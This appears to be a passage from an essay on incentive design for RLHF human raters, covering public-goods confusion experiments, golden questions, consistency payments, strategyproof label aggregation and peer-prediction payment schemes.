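Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his co-authors make the strongest case for confusion. Much of it concerns the strategy method, in which players state in advance how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. Many people write a schedule that rises with the others' gifts, which looks like fairness. But in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found that people divide into the same types when their partners are computers. In *The strategy method conflates confusion with conditional cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin had 845 people complete the strategy-method task twice. They warn that its format may itself suggest a rising schedule to people who are unsure what to do.

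Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separately controlled whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could see others' gifts. Giving declined most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they could also see what others gave. This is consistent with players wanting money and gradually learning how to get it. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached the same conclusion from 237 games. Burton-Chellew and Guérin acknowledge that people may make decisions differently in a modified game.

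If confusion causes giving, explaining the game should reduce giving. Experimenters in Munich told some of their 93 students that giving nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explained why. Average giving differed by 1.7 points out of 20 between those who got the explanation and those who didn't, which was not statistically significant. But the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.4 points, or 1.6 after adjusting for players' beliefs and stated preferences. The explanation also did not improve scores on the comprehension quiz. The students may have already understood the game, or the explanation may have failed to help them understand it. The result would count against confusion as a cause of giving only if they already understood.

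In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave players more training and then compared how they played with human and computer partners. Players gave significantly more to humans, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. The researchers conclude that social preferences, not confusion, drive giving to humans. Players still gave to computers after the training, and the researchers attribute this mainly to social norms.

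Two letters dispute this. Fosgaard and Wengström object that the study had no comparison group with ordinary training, so it cannot show that the extra training reduced confusion. They also take the substantial giving to computers as a sign that confusion remained. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how Wang and colleagues measured understanding. Players had to pass a quiz before starting, and only 2.5% to 4% of them then answered wrongly when asked how much to give to maximise their own earnings if the others gave 30. But on a different question in one of the two experiments, 74% failed to recognise that the amount that earns a player the most in a round does not depend on what the others give.

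A player can answer the first question correctly and still fail the second, perhaps because she thinks her gift can influence the others within the same round. Wang and colleagues do not consider the second question directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. In their *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024), they argue that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for new experiments, but it cannot be used to estimate how much confusion there was in past ones.

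Asking people whether they understood is even less informative. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task. Strømland and colleagues cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% wrongly answered a question much like the one Wang and colleagues used, although these participants had also passed quiz questions first. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure overconfidence, but people who misunderstand something often don't know it.

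In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez let players correct themselves. The paper defines a mistake as behaviour that a person would change if they understood the principle it breaks. In the public goods experiment, 450 people first decided whether to adopt each of two rules, giving nothing and giving everything, and then played ten games. Wherever a choice contradicted a rule the player had adopted, the experimenters explained the conflict, and the player could change the rule, the choice, both or neither. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez conclude that most departures from the dominant strategy were preferences. But players had already taken comprehension checks, which may have removed some of the confusion that other experiments measure. People may also revise an answer because they think the experimenter wants them to, and a control condition without the explanations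 helps to check for this.

Recent work has not settled the debate. Wolff (2025) found that schedules from the strategy method predict average giving in one-shot games fairly well. This suggests that the schedules capture something stable, but that could be a stable misunderstanding. On the evidence so far, both kindness and confusion contribute to giving, and their shares depend on the instructions, the partners and the test of understanding. A developer therefore cannot take 54%, or any other figure from these games, as the rate of confusion among raters.

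### Assigning the preference

The argument continues partly because nobody knows how much each player cares about the others. Where possible, experimenters avoid this kind of problem by deciding what people will want, using the method of induced values that the economist Vernon Smith set out in the 1970s. In a laboratory market, for example, the experimenter tells a buyer that she can redeem a token for $6. If she buys it for $4, she earns $2. The token has no other value to her, so the experimenter knows she should buy at any price below $6 and refuse any price above it.

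An experimenter can use money to set how much a good is worth to a buyer only if the buyer wants more money, understands how her choices affect her pay, and gives the pay more weight than her other reasons for choosing. The public goods game fails the last condition because the experimenter sets how much each token is worth to the player who receives it, but not how much that player values other people's earnings.

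The equivalent for raters is an *assigned preference*, a ranking rule that the experimenter pays a rater to follow, so the experimenter knows the right label. A rater might earn money for choosing whichever answer contains fewer factual errors, whatever she thinks of the style. If the pay matters more to her than her taste does, taste is unlikely to be the reason she picks the other answer. She may still have misread the answers or the rule, or followed a habit. The method measures how reliably she can apply an assigned preference, but it doesn't measure her own preferences.

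### When people miss a dominant choice

Experiments with assigned values have also shown that people often fail to recognise a dominant strategy. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder. Bidding $12 changes her result only if the best rival bid is between $10 and $12. If it is $11, she wins and loses a dollar. Bidding $8 changes her result only if the best rival bid is between $8 and $10. If it is $9, she misses a profit of a dollar. Bidding $10 is therefore dominant.

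Laboratory bidders nevertheless often bid more than the value they were given. This is an easy mistake because a higher bid improves the chance of winning and does not seem to raise the price. Bidders are slow to learn from experience because overbidding usually costs them nothing. Some may also enjoy winning, so even here the experimenter cannot attribute every high bid to confusion.

Timothy Cason and Charles Plott showed how such a mistake can look like a preference. They gave people a card worth $2 and asked them to name a selling price. If a hidden, randomly chosen price was higher than the price they named, they sold the card at the hidden price. Otherwise they redeemed it for $2. Naming $2 is the dominant strategy for the same reason as in the auction. Most people named something else, and many seemed to think they would receive the price they named, which would have made it sensible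 to ask for more. An experimenter who did not know the card was worth $2 would have concluded that these people valued it more highly. Burton-Chellew and Guérin similarly argue that if people in public goods games are confused, we cannot be sure which game they think they are playing.

Shengwu Li explained why some dominant strategies are easier to see than others. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose the price has reached $7 and the item is worth $10 to a bidder. If she leaves, she gets nothing, which is also the worst she can get if she stays and plans to leave at $10. She can see that staying is right without thinking about her rivals. In the sealed auction, a bid of $10 may earn nothing if a rival bids more, and a bid of $12 may earn a large profit if the rivals bid low, so she has to compare the two bids for each set of bids her rivals might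 make.

Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, compared with any alternative, its worst possible outcome from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the alternative's best. In his experiments, people played the dominant strategy more often when it was obviously dominant. Giving nothing in the ordinary public goods game is not obviously dominant, because keeping everything may earn as little as 50 cents and giving everything may earn a dollar. It is obviously dominant in Houser and Kurzban's computer game, where the player already knows the others' total. This is a reason to suspect that their students were less confused with computers than with people.

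### Moving the right answer to the middle

In the standard game, every error looks like kindness because the dominant choice is to give nothing. Andreoni points out that if the predicted choice were inside the range, people could also err by giving too little. One way to do this is to make the first 25 tokens a player keeps worth a cent each and any others worth nothing, while each token she gives still pays half a cent to each of the four players.

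| Her gift | Value of tokens kept | Her return from her own gift | Total, before the others' gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 15 tokens | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| 25 tokens | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 35 tokens | 15 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 50 tokens | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Giving 25 tokens earns a player the most, whatever the others do. A kind player will give more, at the same cost as before, half a cent per token. Giving less hurts both the player and the group, so it is a sign of error (or spite).

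Errors in both directions pose a different danger because they can cancel out in the average and make people seem to understand the game better than they do. Andreoni gives an example from his earlier work, where the predicted choice lay inside the range of possible choices. One group faced a tax that went toward the public good, and the other did not. If people cared only about money, both groups should have provided the same amount. The taxed group provided significantly more, which indicated kindness. But neither group alone differed significantly from the prediction for selfish players, so with only one group he might have concluded that nobody was kind.

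The exact middle is also a poor place for the dominant choice, because a confused player may pick the middle without thinking. It is better to use two positions. If the first 35 kept tokens are valuable, giving 15 is dominant, and if only the first 15 are valuable, giving 35 is dominant. Suppose a share c of players ignore the payoffs and give 25 on average, while everyone else gives k tokens more than the dominant amount out of kindness. The average gifts are then

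(1 − c) × (15 + k) + 25c and (1 − c) × (35 + k) + 25c

The difference between the two averages is 20 × (1 − c). If the averages are 21.5 and 35.5 tokens, the difference is 14, so c is 0.3 and k is 5. The calculation assumes that kindness adds the same amount in both versions and that confused players do not respond to the payoffs. With raters, the experimenter would instead pay sometimes for choosing the longer answer and sometimes for choosing the shorter one.

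## Making honest answers the best choice whatever other raters do

An assigned preference works because the experimenter decides what the rater should want. On ordinary pairs, the developer needs the rater's own view and must make reporting it her best choice whatever the other raters do. A rater can gain from a label through her pay or her influence on the finished model. These incentives need separate remedies, because a rater on a flat fee may still want to steer the model, and one who doesn't care about the model may still want to finish the work quickly.

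### Golden questions as a contract

A rater paid a flat fee per label earns the most per hour by clicking without reading. Buyers of labels therefore often hide *golden questions*, items with known answers, among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who answer them correctly. A rater then has no reason to think about what the others will say, as with the answer key in the jumper example.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model this as a contract between a buyer and a rater whose effort the buyer cannot see. In one version, the rater reads a share of the pairs carefully and picks at random between the two answers in the rest. The buyer estimates that share from n golden questions and pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The rater knows this rule and chooses the share that best balances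 pay against effort. She is risk-averse, so an uncertain bonus is worth less to her than its average value.

Suppose a careful reader gets 95% of golden questions right, and the bonus is $5 for getting at least 80% right.

| Share of pairs she reads carefully | Chance of the bonus, 10 golden questions | Chance of the bonus, 100 golden questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | about 0% |
| Four fifths | 85% | 96% |
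| All | 99% | about 100% |

With ten golden questions, reading all the pairs instead of none raises her average bonus by $4.67, so she gains by reading them if she would do the work for less than that. But reading the last fifth of the pairs adds only 72 cents. With a hundred golden questions, reading the last fifth adds only 18 cents, because the test is more accurate and a rater who skips that fifth is almost sure to pass. The buyer can raise the pass mark, but then some careful raters fail through bad luck, and they want higher wages to accept that risk.

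This is why adding golden questions helps so slowly. Liu, Cai and colleagues compare the buyer's position with an ideal in which the buyer could observe effort directly. Under a pass-or-fail bonus, the loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 divides the loss by only about 2.4. If raters' effort stayed fixed, the chance of misjudging them would instead fall exponentially. The formula gives only the rate for large n, so a buyer can't use it to work out how many questions are enough, though Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest a few tens to a hundred. Paying in proportion to the share of right answers shrinks the loss faster, in proportion to 1/n, but gives the buyer less control over how much effort the rater chooses.

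The theory also suggests choosing questions with a highly certain answer, because if careful raters split evenly on a pair, a "wrong" answer doesn't reveal carelessness. The questions also need the same format as ordinary items, or raters will take care only where they spot a test. To find suitable pairs, Liu, Cai and colleagues select those on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then screen them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's preference matched the recorded label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

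This method could add a shared convention to the answer key. A reward model that has learned to favour length will be most confident where one answer is much longer, so golden questions chosen this way would reward raters for picking the longer answer. The developer should include some golden questions in which the shorter answer is clearly right.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people from Prolific, a site that supplies paid study participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on an attention check. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like any other pair. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

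| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy, raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones somewhat better. The difference is small. One pair in seven is 14 percentage points, so even the larger gap is less than one pair per rater. With only two golden questions, someone flipping a coin would pass a quarter of the time. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it shows that golden questions can sort raters but not that the bonus made anyone more careful.

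The seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers. Golden questions cannot check labels on matters of taste, and may even distort them, because a rater who cannot tell which items are golden may answer every disputed pair as she imagines the buyer would.

### Paying for consistency

Where no key exists, companies often have an expert relabel some of a rater's pairs and count how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how much this reveals. Let p be the chance that a careful rater picks A and q the chance that the expert does. If the rater reads a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest, they agree with probability

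1/2 + (η/2) × c, where c is the average of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

If p and q are both 0.70, c is 0.16. The expert then agrees with a fully careful rater 58% of the time and with a coin-flipper 50% of the time, so it takes many checks to tell the two raters apart. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 labels per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. They point out that a company with the budget to check that many labels could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

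Their alternative is to show the rater some pairs twice. A coin-flipper matches her earlier label half the time. A careful rater matches it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures how unstable her careful judgements are. The overall match rate is

1/2 + (η/2) × (1 − δ)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, so repeated pairs reveal more than expert checks when 1 − δ is larger than c. The difference can be large. If δ is 0.1, c is 0.16 and the rater reads 90% of pairs carefully, one repeated pair carries about as much information about her effort as 90 expert checks. (The measure here is Fisher information, which describes how sharply data can pin down an unknown number.)

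That advantage depends on why careful raters split 70/30. In the divided population from the earlier table, where everyone has a firm view, δ is near zero and repeats work very well. In the wavering population, where the repeat rate is 58%, 1 − δ is 0.16, which equals c, so repeats have no advantage. The paper's main contract simulations use a δ of 0.02, which means that careful raters contradict themselves on one pair in a hundred. That is optimistic for close questions of taste.

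Paying for consistency creates a more serious problem. Suppose a rater earns $10 times the share of repeated pairs on which her labels match. With δ at 0.1, a rater who reads everything carefully earns $9.50 on average, while one who always picks the longer answer earns the full $10 in a fraction of the time. Her pay doesn't depend on other raters, so following the length rule is her dominant strategy. The model leaves this out because it treats every careless label as a coin flip. A golden question where the right answer is the shorter one would catch her, but it can't show whether she also follows length on matters of taste.

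### When a rater wants to change the model

A bonus does little to influence a rater who cares about the model. On questions of taste, he can label as he likes and still earn the bonus, as long as he is consistent. His incentive to answer honestly depends on how the developer combines the labels.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call an RLHF method *strategyproof* if labelling according to one's own reward function is a dominant strategy. This means that, whatever labels the others supply, a rater cannot on average get a model he likes better by reporting false preferences. A method is ε-strategyproof if misreporting can gain him at most ε. The reward function describes what he wants the model to do, which may differ from his judgement of which answer is better. By this definition, the shop owner who wants models to send people to dry cleaners is honest when he picks the answer that recommends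 one.

They assume that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features. Their simplest example has two raters, one of whom might value only thoroughness and the other only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, while B has 0.75 of thoroughness and no warmth. A method that adds up the raters' scores gives A a total of 1 and B 0.75, so it chooses A, and the first rater gets 0.5. If he pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes thoroughness, A's reported total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The method then chooses B, which gives him 0.75 and the other rater nothing.

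One misreporter can do far more damage than this. In an example with numbers like those in the paper's proof, ten raters each give a weight of 1 to clear advice, the shop owner gives a weight of 1 to mentions of dry cleaning, and nobody cares about headings.

| | Clear advice | Dry cleaning | Headings | Total if all are honest | Total after the shop owner misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
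| Answer B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 9.95 |

To get B chosen, the shop owner labels as if he cared only about headings, with a weight of 10. He gains 0.10, and the other ten raters lose everything. He can express such a strong preference with simple clicks because the method fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater, so someone who nearly always picks the answer with more headings appears to care about them intensely. Ordinary pooled training gives each label the same weight, so one rater in eleven has less influence, although the earlier Borda example showed that a group can still gain by misreporting.

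### The price of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method must in the worst case lose at least (k − 1)/k of the achievable welfare, meaning the raters' average satisfaction with the model. This minimum worst-case loss is half with two raters and 90% with ten, and collecting more labels does not reduce it.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. If a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and is strategyproof, meaning no voter can gain by lying, then one fixed voter always decides the result. An election is a special case of RLHF in which each candidate is an answer with its own feature. A strategyproof way of training the model would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule, and the theorem would apply to it.

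Suppose one of ten raters is the dictator. He values A at 1 and B at slightly less, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The dictator picks A, which has a total value of about 1, although B has a total value of nearly 10. Choosing the dictator by lottery helps in this case, but it fails if each rater has a different favourite and they all rank B a close second, because whoever wins the lottery picks an answer that pleases only one person.

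The bound covers every preference raters could have. If the developer knows something about the form of those preferences, better methods may exist.

### Why a median is harder to move

Suppose five raters each report how much weight the model should give to brevity, and their reports are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.46 and the median is 0.4. If the last rater reports 5, the mean rises to 1.28, but the median stays at 0.4. If the mean sets the weight, she can get the 0.9 she wants by reporting 3.1. If the median sets it, no report can bring the result closer to 0.9, and a report below 0.4 moves it further away.

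This works only if raters have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning each rater has one ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, credits Hervé Moulin with the general result, from 1980, on which rules are strategyproof for such preferences. Without single-peaked preferences, the guarantee disappears, as *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes. If the last rater wanted 0.9 but disliked compromise so much that she preferred 0.3 to 0.4, she could report 0.1 and get 0.3.

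A reward model has many weights, so Kleine Buening and colleagues take a median for each one. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's labels by maximum likelihood, which gives an estimated weight for every feature.
2. Around each rater's estimates, mark out the region of weights that the labels leave plausible.
3. Take one plausible set of weights per rater and find the median for each feature. Doing this for every combination gives a set of possible medians.
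4. Score each candidate way of answering by its value under the least favourable of those medians.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

Ten of the eleven raters in the example give headings a weight of zero, so the median weight for headings is zero whatever the shop owner does, and A wins.

The guarantee requires that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. The model then pushes each feature as far up or down as it can, depending on the sign of that feature's median weight, so each rater in effect votes separately on each feature. But real features often conflict. A three-line answer cannot explain everything, so a rater who votes honestly for brevity may lose explanations he cares about more.

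Such links can reward false reports, as a funding vote run by the blockchain project Optimism illustrates. According to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025), if the organisers take the median for each project and then rescale the results to add up to the whole budget, the rule is no longer strategyproof. In one example with three voters, a voter who reports falsely reduces the distance between the result and her ideal allocation from 0.1285 to 0.0962.

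Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate weights from noisy labels. A rater who mildly prefers brevity may exaggerate that preference so that the estimate doesn't come out negative by chance. The bound on his gain scales as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels halve it. The pairs he compares must also vary in every feature, since a lie could push the model toward any kind of answer.

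Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that, with enough raters and labels, the method also approaches the best possible welfare. Their proof assumes that the median approaches the mean as raters are added, which is not true of lopsided populations. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the mean is +0.6 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The method would then suppress a feature that adds to average welfare. The method ignores the size of people's reports, which makes exaggeration useless but also discards sincere information about who cares most.

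### Simpler rules

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study rules that are easier to explain to raters. One holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face. Another picks a rater at random and does what that person would do. Both are strategyproof if a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features, added up over separate choices between two answers. A false vote on one choice can only make the answer the rater likes less more likely, and it doesn't affect the other choices.

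The random rule can also waste welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, and in the worst case the loss has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rule on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers (from 2,387 raters). The rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four.

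Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof as raters become fully decisive. A rater who would honestly choose A 70% of the time has a reason to choose it every time, but one who already does so cannot exaggerate further. Decisive raters could still gain by lying in the Borda example because the finished model there always gives the top-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume that the finished model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward high-scoring answers, so raters may well still have a reason to lie in practice.

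### Switching the rule

A developer can look for strategic misreporting by having raters judge the same pairs twice, for the same pay, and changing only the rule for combining their labels. Raters may gain by misreporting under the first rule, but the second makes honesty their best choice whatever other raters do, so anyone who was misreporting to exploit the first rule has no reason to continue.

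The hundred raters from the Borda example could label answers under either of two rules. Under the *average-wins rule*, the model will always give whichever of A, B and C has the highest average win rate. Under the *random-rater rule*, whenever the model must choose between two of the answers, it will follow the label of one rater drawn at random for that pair. The two rules give raters different incentives when they compare B with C.

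| Rater's true ranking | Number of raters | Label that can help them, average-wins rule | Best label, random-rater rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | C | B |
| B, C, A | 30 | B | B |
| C, B, A | 10 | B | C |

Raters who favour A can help it, as before, by claiming to prefer C to B. Those who favour C can see that it will probably lose, and since they prefer B to A, they can help B by claiming to prefer it to C. If eleven of the first group and all ten of the second misreport in these ways, the share choosing B over C only falls from 90% to 89%. The developer therefore has to check which raters' labels change between the rules, not just the totals.

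On the other two pairs, nobody in this example gains by lying under either rule. If labels change there too, the likely cause is wavering, tiredness or a change in how carefully people read. A separate group that judges everything twice under the same rule shows how often labels change anyway. Half of the main group should start with one rule and half with the other.

The description of the rule may also change what raters think of the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) warns that showing raters how a model behaves can shift their preferences. This is another reason for the two versions of the instructions to differ only in the sentence about the rule. If labels then change mainly on B against C, and in the directions shown in the table, strategy is the most plausible explanation.

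Labels that stay the same are harder to interpret. The raters may be honest, may not care what the model does, or may think that one label among thousands cannot matter. They may also have misunderstood the rules, which is plausible because people often miss dominant strategies in laboratory experiments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the labels will be combined, and a rater who doesn't understand this cannot exploit it.

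The test therefore needs a comprehension check, such as a short game with an assigned preference. The experimenter shows a rater the other raters' labels, pays her $2 if A wins under the average-wins rule, and sees whether she picks C over B. A similar round checks whether she understands the random-rater rule. If she finds the profitable label in the game but kept her labels the same in the real task, honesty or indifference is a better explanation than confusion. The game should come after the real labelling because it teaches people how to manipulate the result.

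The shop owner would pass this test without changing any labels, because picking the answer that recommends a dry cleaner serves him under both rules. A strategyproof rule gives him no reason to misstate what he wants from the model, but it doesn't make him report which answer is better. To detect him, the developer has to take away his influence, for instance by telling raters, truthfully, that their labels on some pairs will never train a model. If he then prefers the three-line answer, his earlier choice was probably an attempt to steer the model. Some raters may also read less carefully when nothing depends on their labels, so these pairs need golden questions too.

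## Paying raters for agreement, and the several equilibria this creates

When there is no answer key, the buyer can still compare a rater's labels with other raters' labels on the same pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore includes payments based on such comparisons among the ways to get honest labels for RLHF.

The simplest rule of this kind is an *agreement payment*, such as the dollar for matching in the jumper example. It can encourage honesty because a rater's own opinion is some evidence of what others think. If she finds the three-line answer more useful, she has some reason to expect that others will too. But she may still expect them to disagree, like the rater who preferred A and expected her partner to pick B.

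### Scoring a label as a forecast

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way around this, called *peer prediction*. The buyer treats each label as a forecast of another rater's label and pays according to how accurate it is. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) explains the version with two possible answers.

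The buyer has to know how opinions go together. Suppose 25% of raters prefer A. Those who prefer A expect 40% of the others to agree with them, and those who prefer B expect only 20% of the others to prefer A. When a rater picks A, the buyer enters a forecast of 40% on her behalf, and when she picks B, a forecast of 20%. The buyer then looks at one other rater's label and applies a formula under which people do best, on average, if the forecast is what they really believe. The Brier score is one:

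score = 1 − 2 × (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the other rater picked A and 0 if not

In dollars, this gives:

| Her label | Other rater picks A | Other rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A (forecast 40%) | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| B (forecast 20%) | −0.28 | 0.92 |

If the other raters are honest, a rater who prefers A expects 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 52 cents from picking A and 44 cents from picking B. She can give her real opinion even though she expects to be in the minority. A rater who prefers B also does better by being honest, expecting 68 cents rather than 60.

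But suppose the others always pick B, whatever they think. Picking B earns her 92 cents and picking A earns 68, so she should pick B too. Everyone picking B is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays better than honesty, which earns each rater 64 cents on average.

Better payment formulas can change how much raters earn in the uniform equilibrium, but they cannot remove every uninformative equilibrium. If nobody else's label depends on what they think of the answers, a rater's own opinion does not help predict those labels. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a buyer who pays for agreement can then reward raters only for coordinating, since the payment does not depend on accuracy.

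### Who loses when coordination fails

The classic demonstration of coordination failure in the economists' sense, which leaves the players themselves worse off, is the minimum-effort game of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, and each student earned, in dollars,

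0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

If everyone else chooses the same effort, a student does best by choosing it too, so there are seven equilibria of this kind. All the students prefer the one at effort 7. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% were choosing effort 1.

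The students had understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free in a second stage, so that effort 7 was a dominant strategy, 84% chose it immediately and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% dropped to effort 1 within five rounds. Crawford attributes the collapse to uncertainty about the other players.

In a large group, a little of that uncertainty can make low effort the better choice. Suppose a student thinks that each of 15 others will choose effort 7 with probability 0.95 and effort 1 otherwise. All 15 choose 7 with probability 0.46, so effort 7 earns 66 cents on average, less than the certain 70 cents from effort 1. With a single, equally reliable partner, effort 7 earns $1.24 on average. Among students in fixed pairs, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds, but pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend. Fatas, Neugebauer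 and Perote (2004) point out that the pessimistic conclusion about large groups rests on seven independent observations.

By contrast, when raters all choose by length, only the buyer loses, which affects the remedy. Small fixed groups and a chance to learn what their partners do helped the students reach the outcome they wanted, but the same conditions could help raters settle on length.

Raters may settle on a rule by chance. In a related game, students earned more when their effort was close to the group's median and when that median was high. Groups nearly always converged on the first round's median. Raters who can see one another's labels might adopt whichever feature most of them happened to favor in the first batch.

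### The candy experiment

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people paid by peer prediction would find the honest equilibrium or a uniform one. They recruited 3,533 people, including those in a pilot, on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games.

The players read a story about children trick-or-treating. A house is one of two types with equal probability. One type gives out 20% M&M's and the other 70%, and the rest of the candies are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy from the same house. A clown then asks each child which candy it was, and pays according to what all the children claim. The candy represents a rater's opinion, and the claim represents her label. Because the experimenters handed out the candies, they knew which claims were honest.

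In the first treatment, three players stayed together for 20 rounds. The clown compared each claim with that of one other player, chosen at random:

| Player's claim | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Gummy bears | 0.30 | 1.20 |

A player who receives M&M's can work out that another player has a 59% chance of having them too. If the others are honest, she earns $0.92 on average by claiming M&M's and $0.67 by claiming gummy bears. Honesty is then also best for a player who receives gummy bears, and honest play earns $0.91 overall. But each player earns $1.20 if everyone always claims gummy bears, and $1.50 if everyone always claims M&M's.

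The second treatment paid 1.50 for any match and 0.10 otherwise. Gao, Mao and colleagues thought players might fail to agree on a single claim, because either claim would pay the same if everyone made it.

The third and fourth treatments put four players together and based each payment on all three of the other claims.

| Others claiming M&M's | Third treatment, claim M&M's | Third treatment, claim gummy bears | Fourth treatment, claim M&M's | Fourth treatment, claim gummy bears |
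|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the third treatment, uniform claims are not an equilibrium, because a player in a unanimous group can raise her pay from 0.80 to 0.90 by claiming the other candy. There is still an equilibrium that ignores the candies, in which three players always make one claim and the fourth always makes the other. In the fourth treatment, which lasted 30 rounds, uniform claims are an equilibrium but pay only 0.15, compared with 0.50 for honest play.

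A fifth group, the control, earned a flat 0.90 per round whatever they claimed.

### What the players did

A single claim does not reveal a player's strategy, because someone who receives M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest or may claim M&M's every time. Gao, Mao and colleagues therefore fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which treats the strategy as unobserved and allows it to change between rounds. The model describes each strategy by two probabilities, that of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and that of claiming them after receiving gummy bears. These are 1 and 0 for a perfectly honest player, and 1 and 1 for a player who always claims M&M's.

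They did not specify these strategies in the model beforehand, but the fit recovered them. With four strategies per treatment, the fit for the first treatment included one at 0.99 and 0.04 and another at 1.00 and 0.99. They then estimated the most likely sequence of strategies for each player. A simpler method, which checked whether a group's claims fitted one equilibrium from some round to the end, gave almost the same results.

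| Treatment | Honest play earns | Uniform claims earn | Players honest throughout | Games ending in an equilibrium of fixed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 1.20 or 1.50 | 15% | about 46%, all M&M's |
| Second | 0.98 | 1.50 | 32% honest at the start | 36%, all gummy bears |
| Third | 0.91 | 0.80 | 20% | under 5%, split three to one |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.15 | 16% | under 2%, all M&M's |
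| Flat pay | 0.90 | 0.90 | 67% | – |

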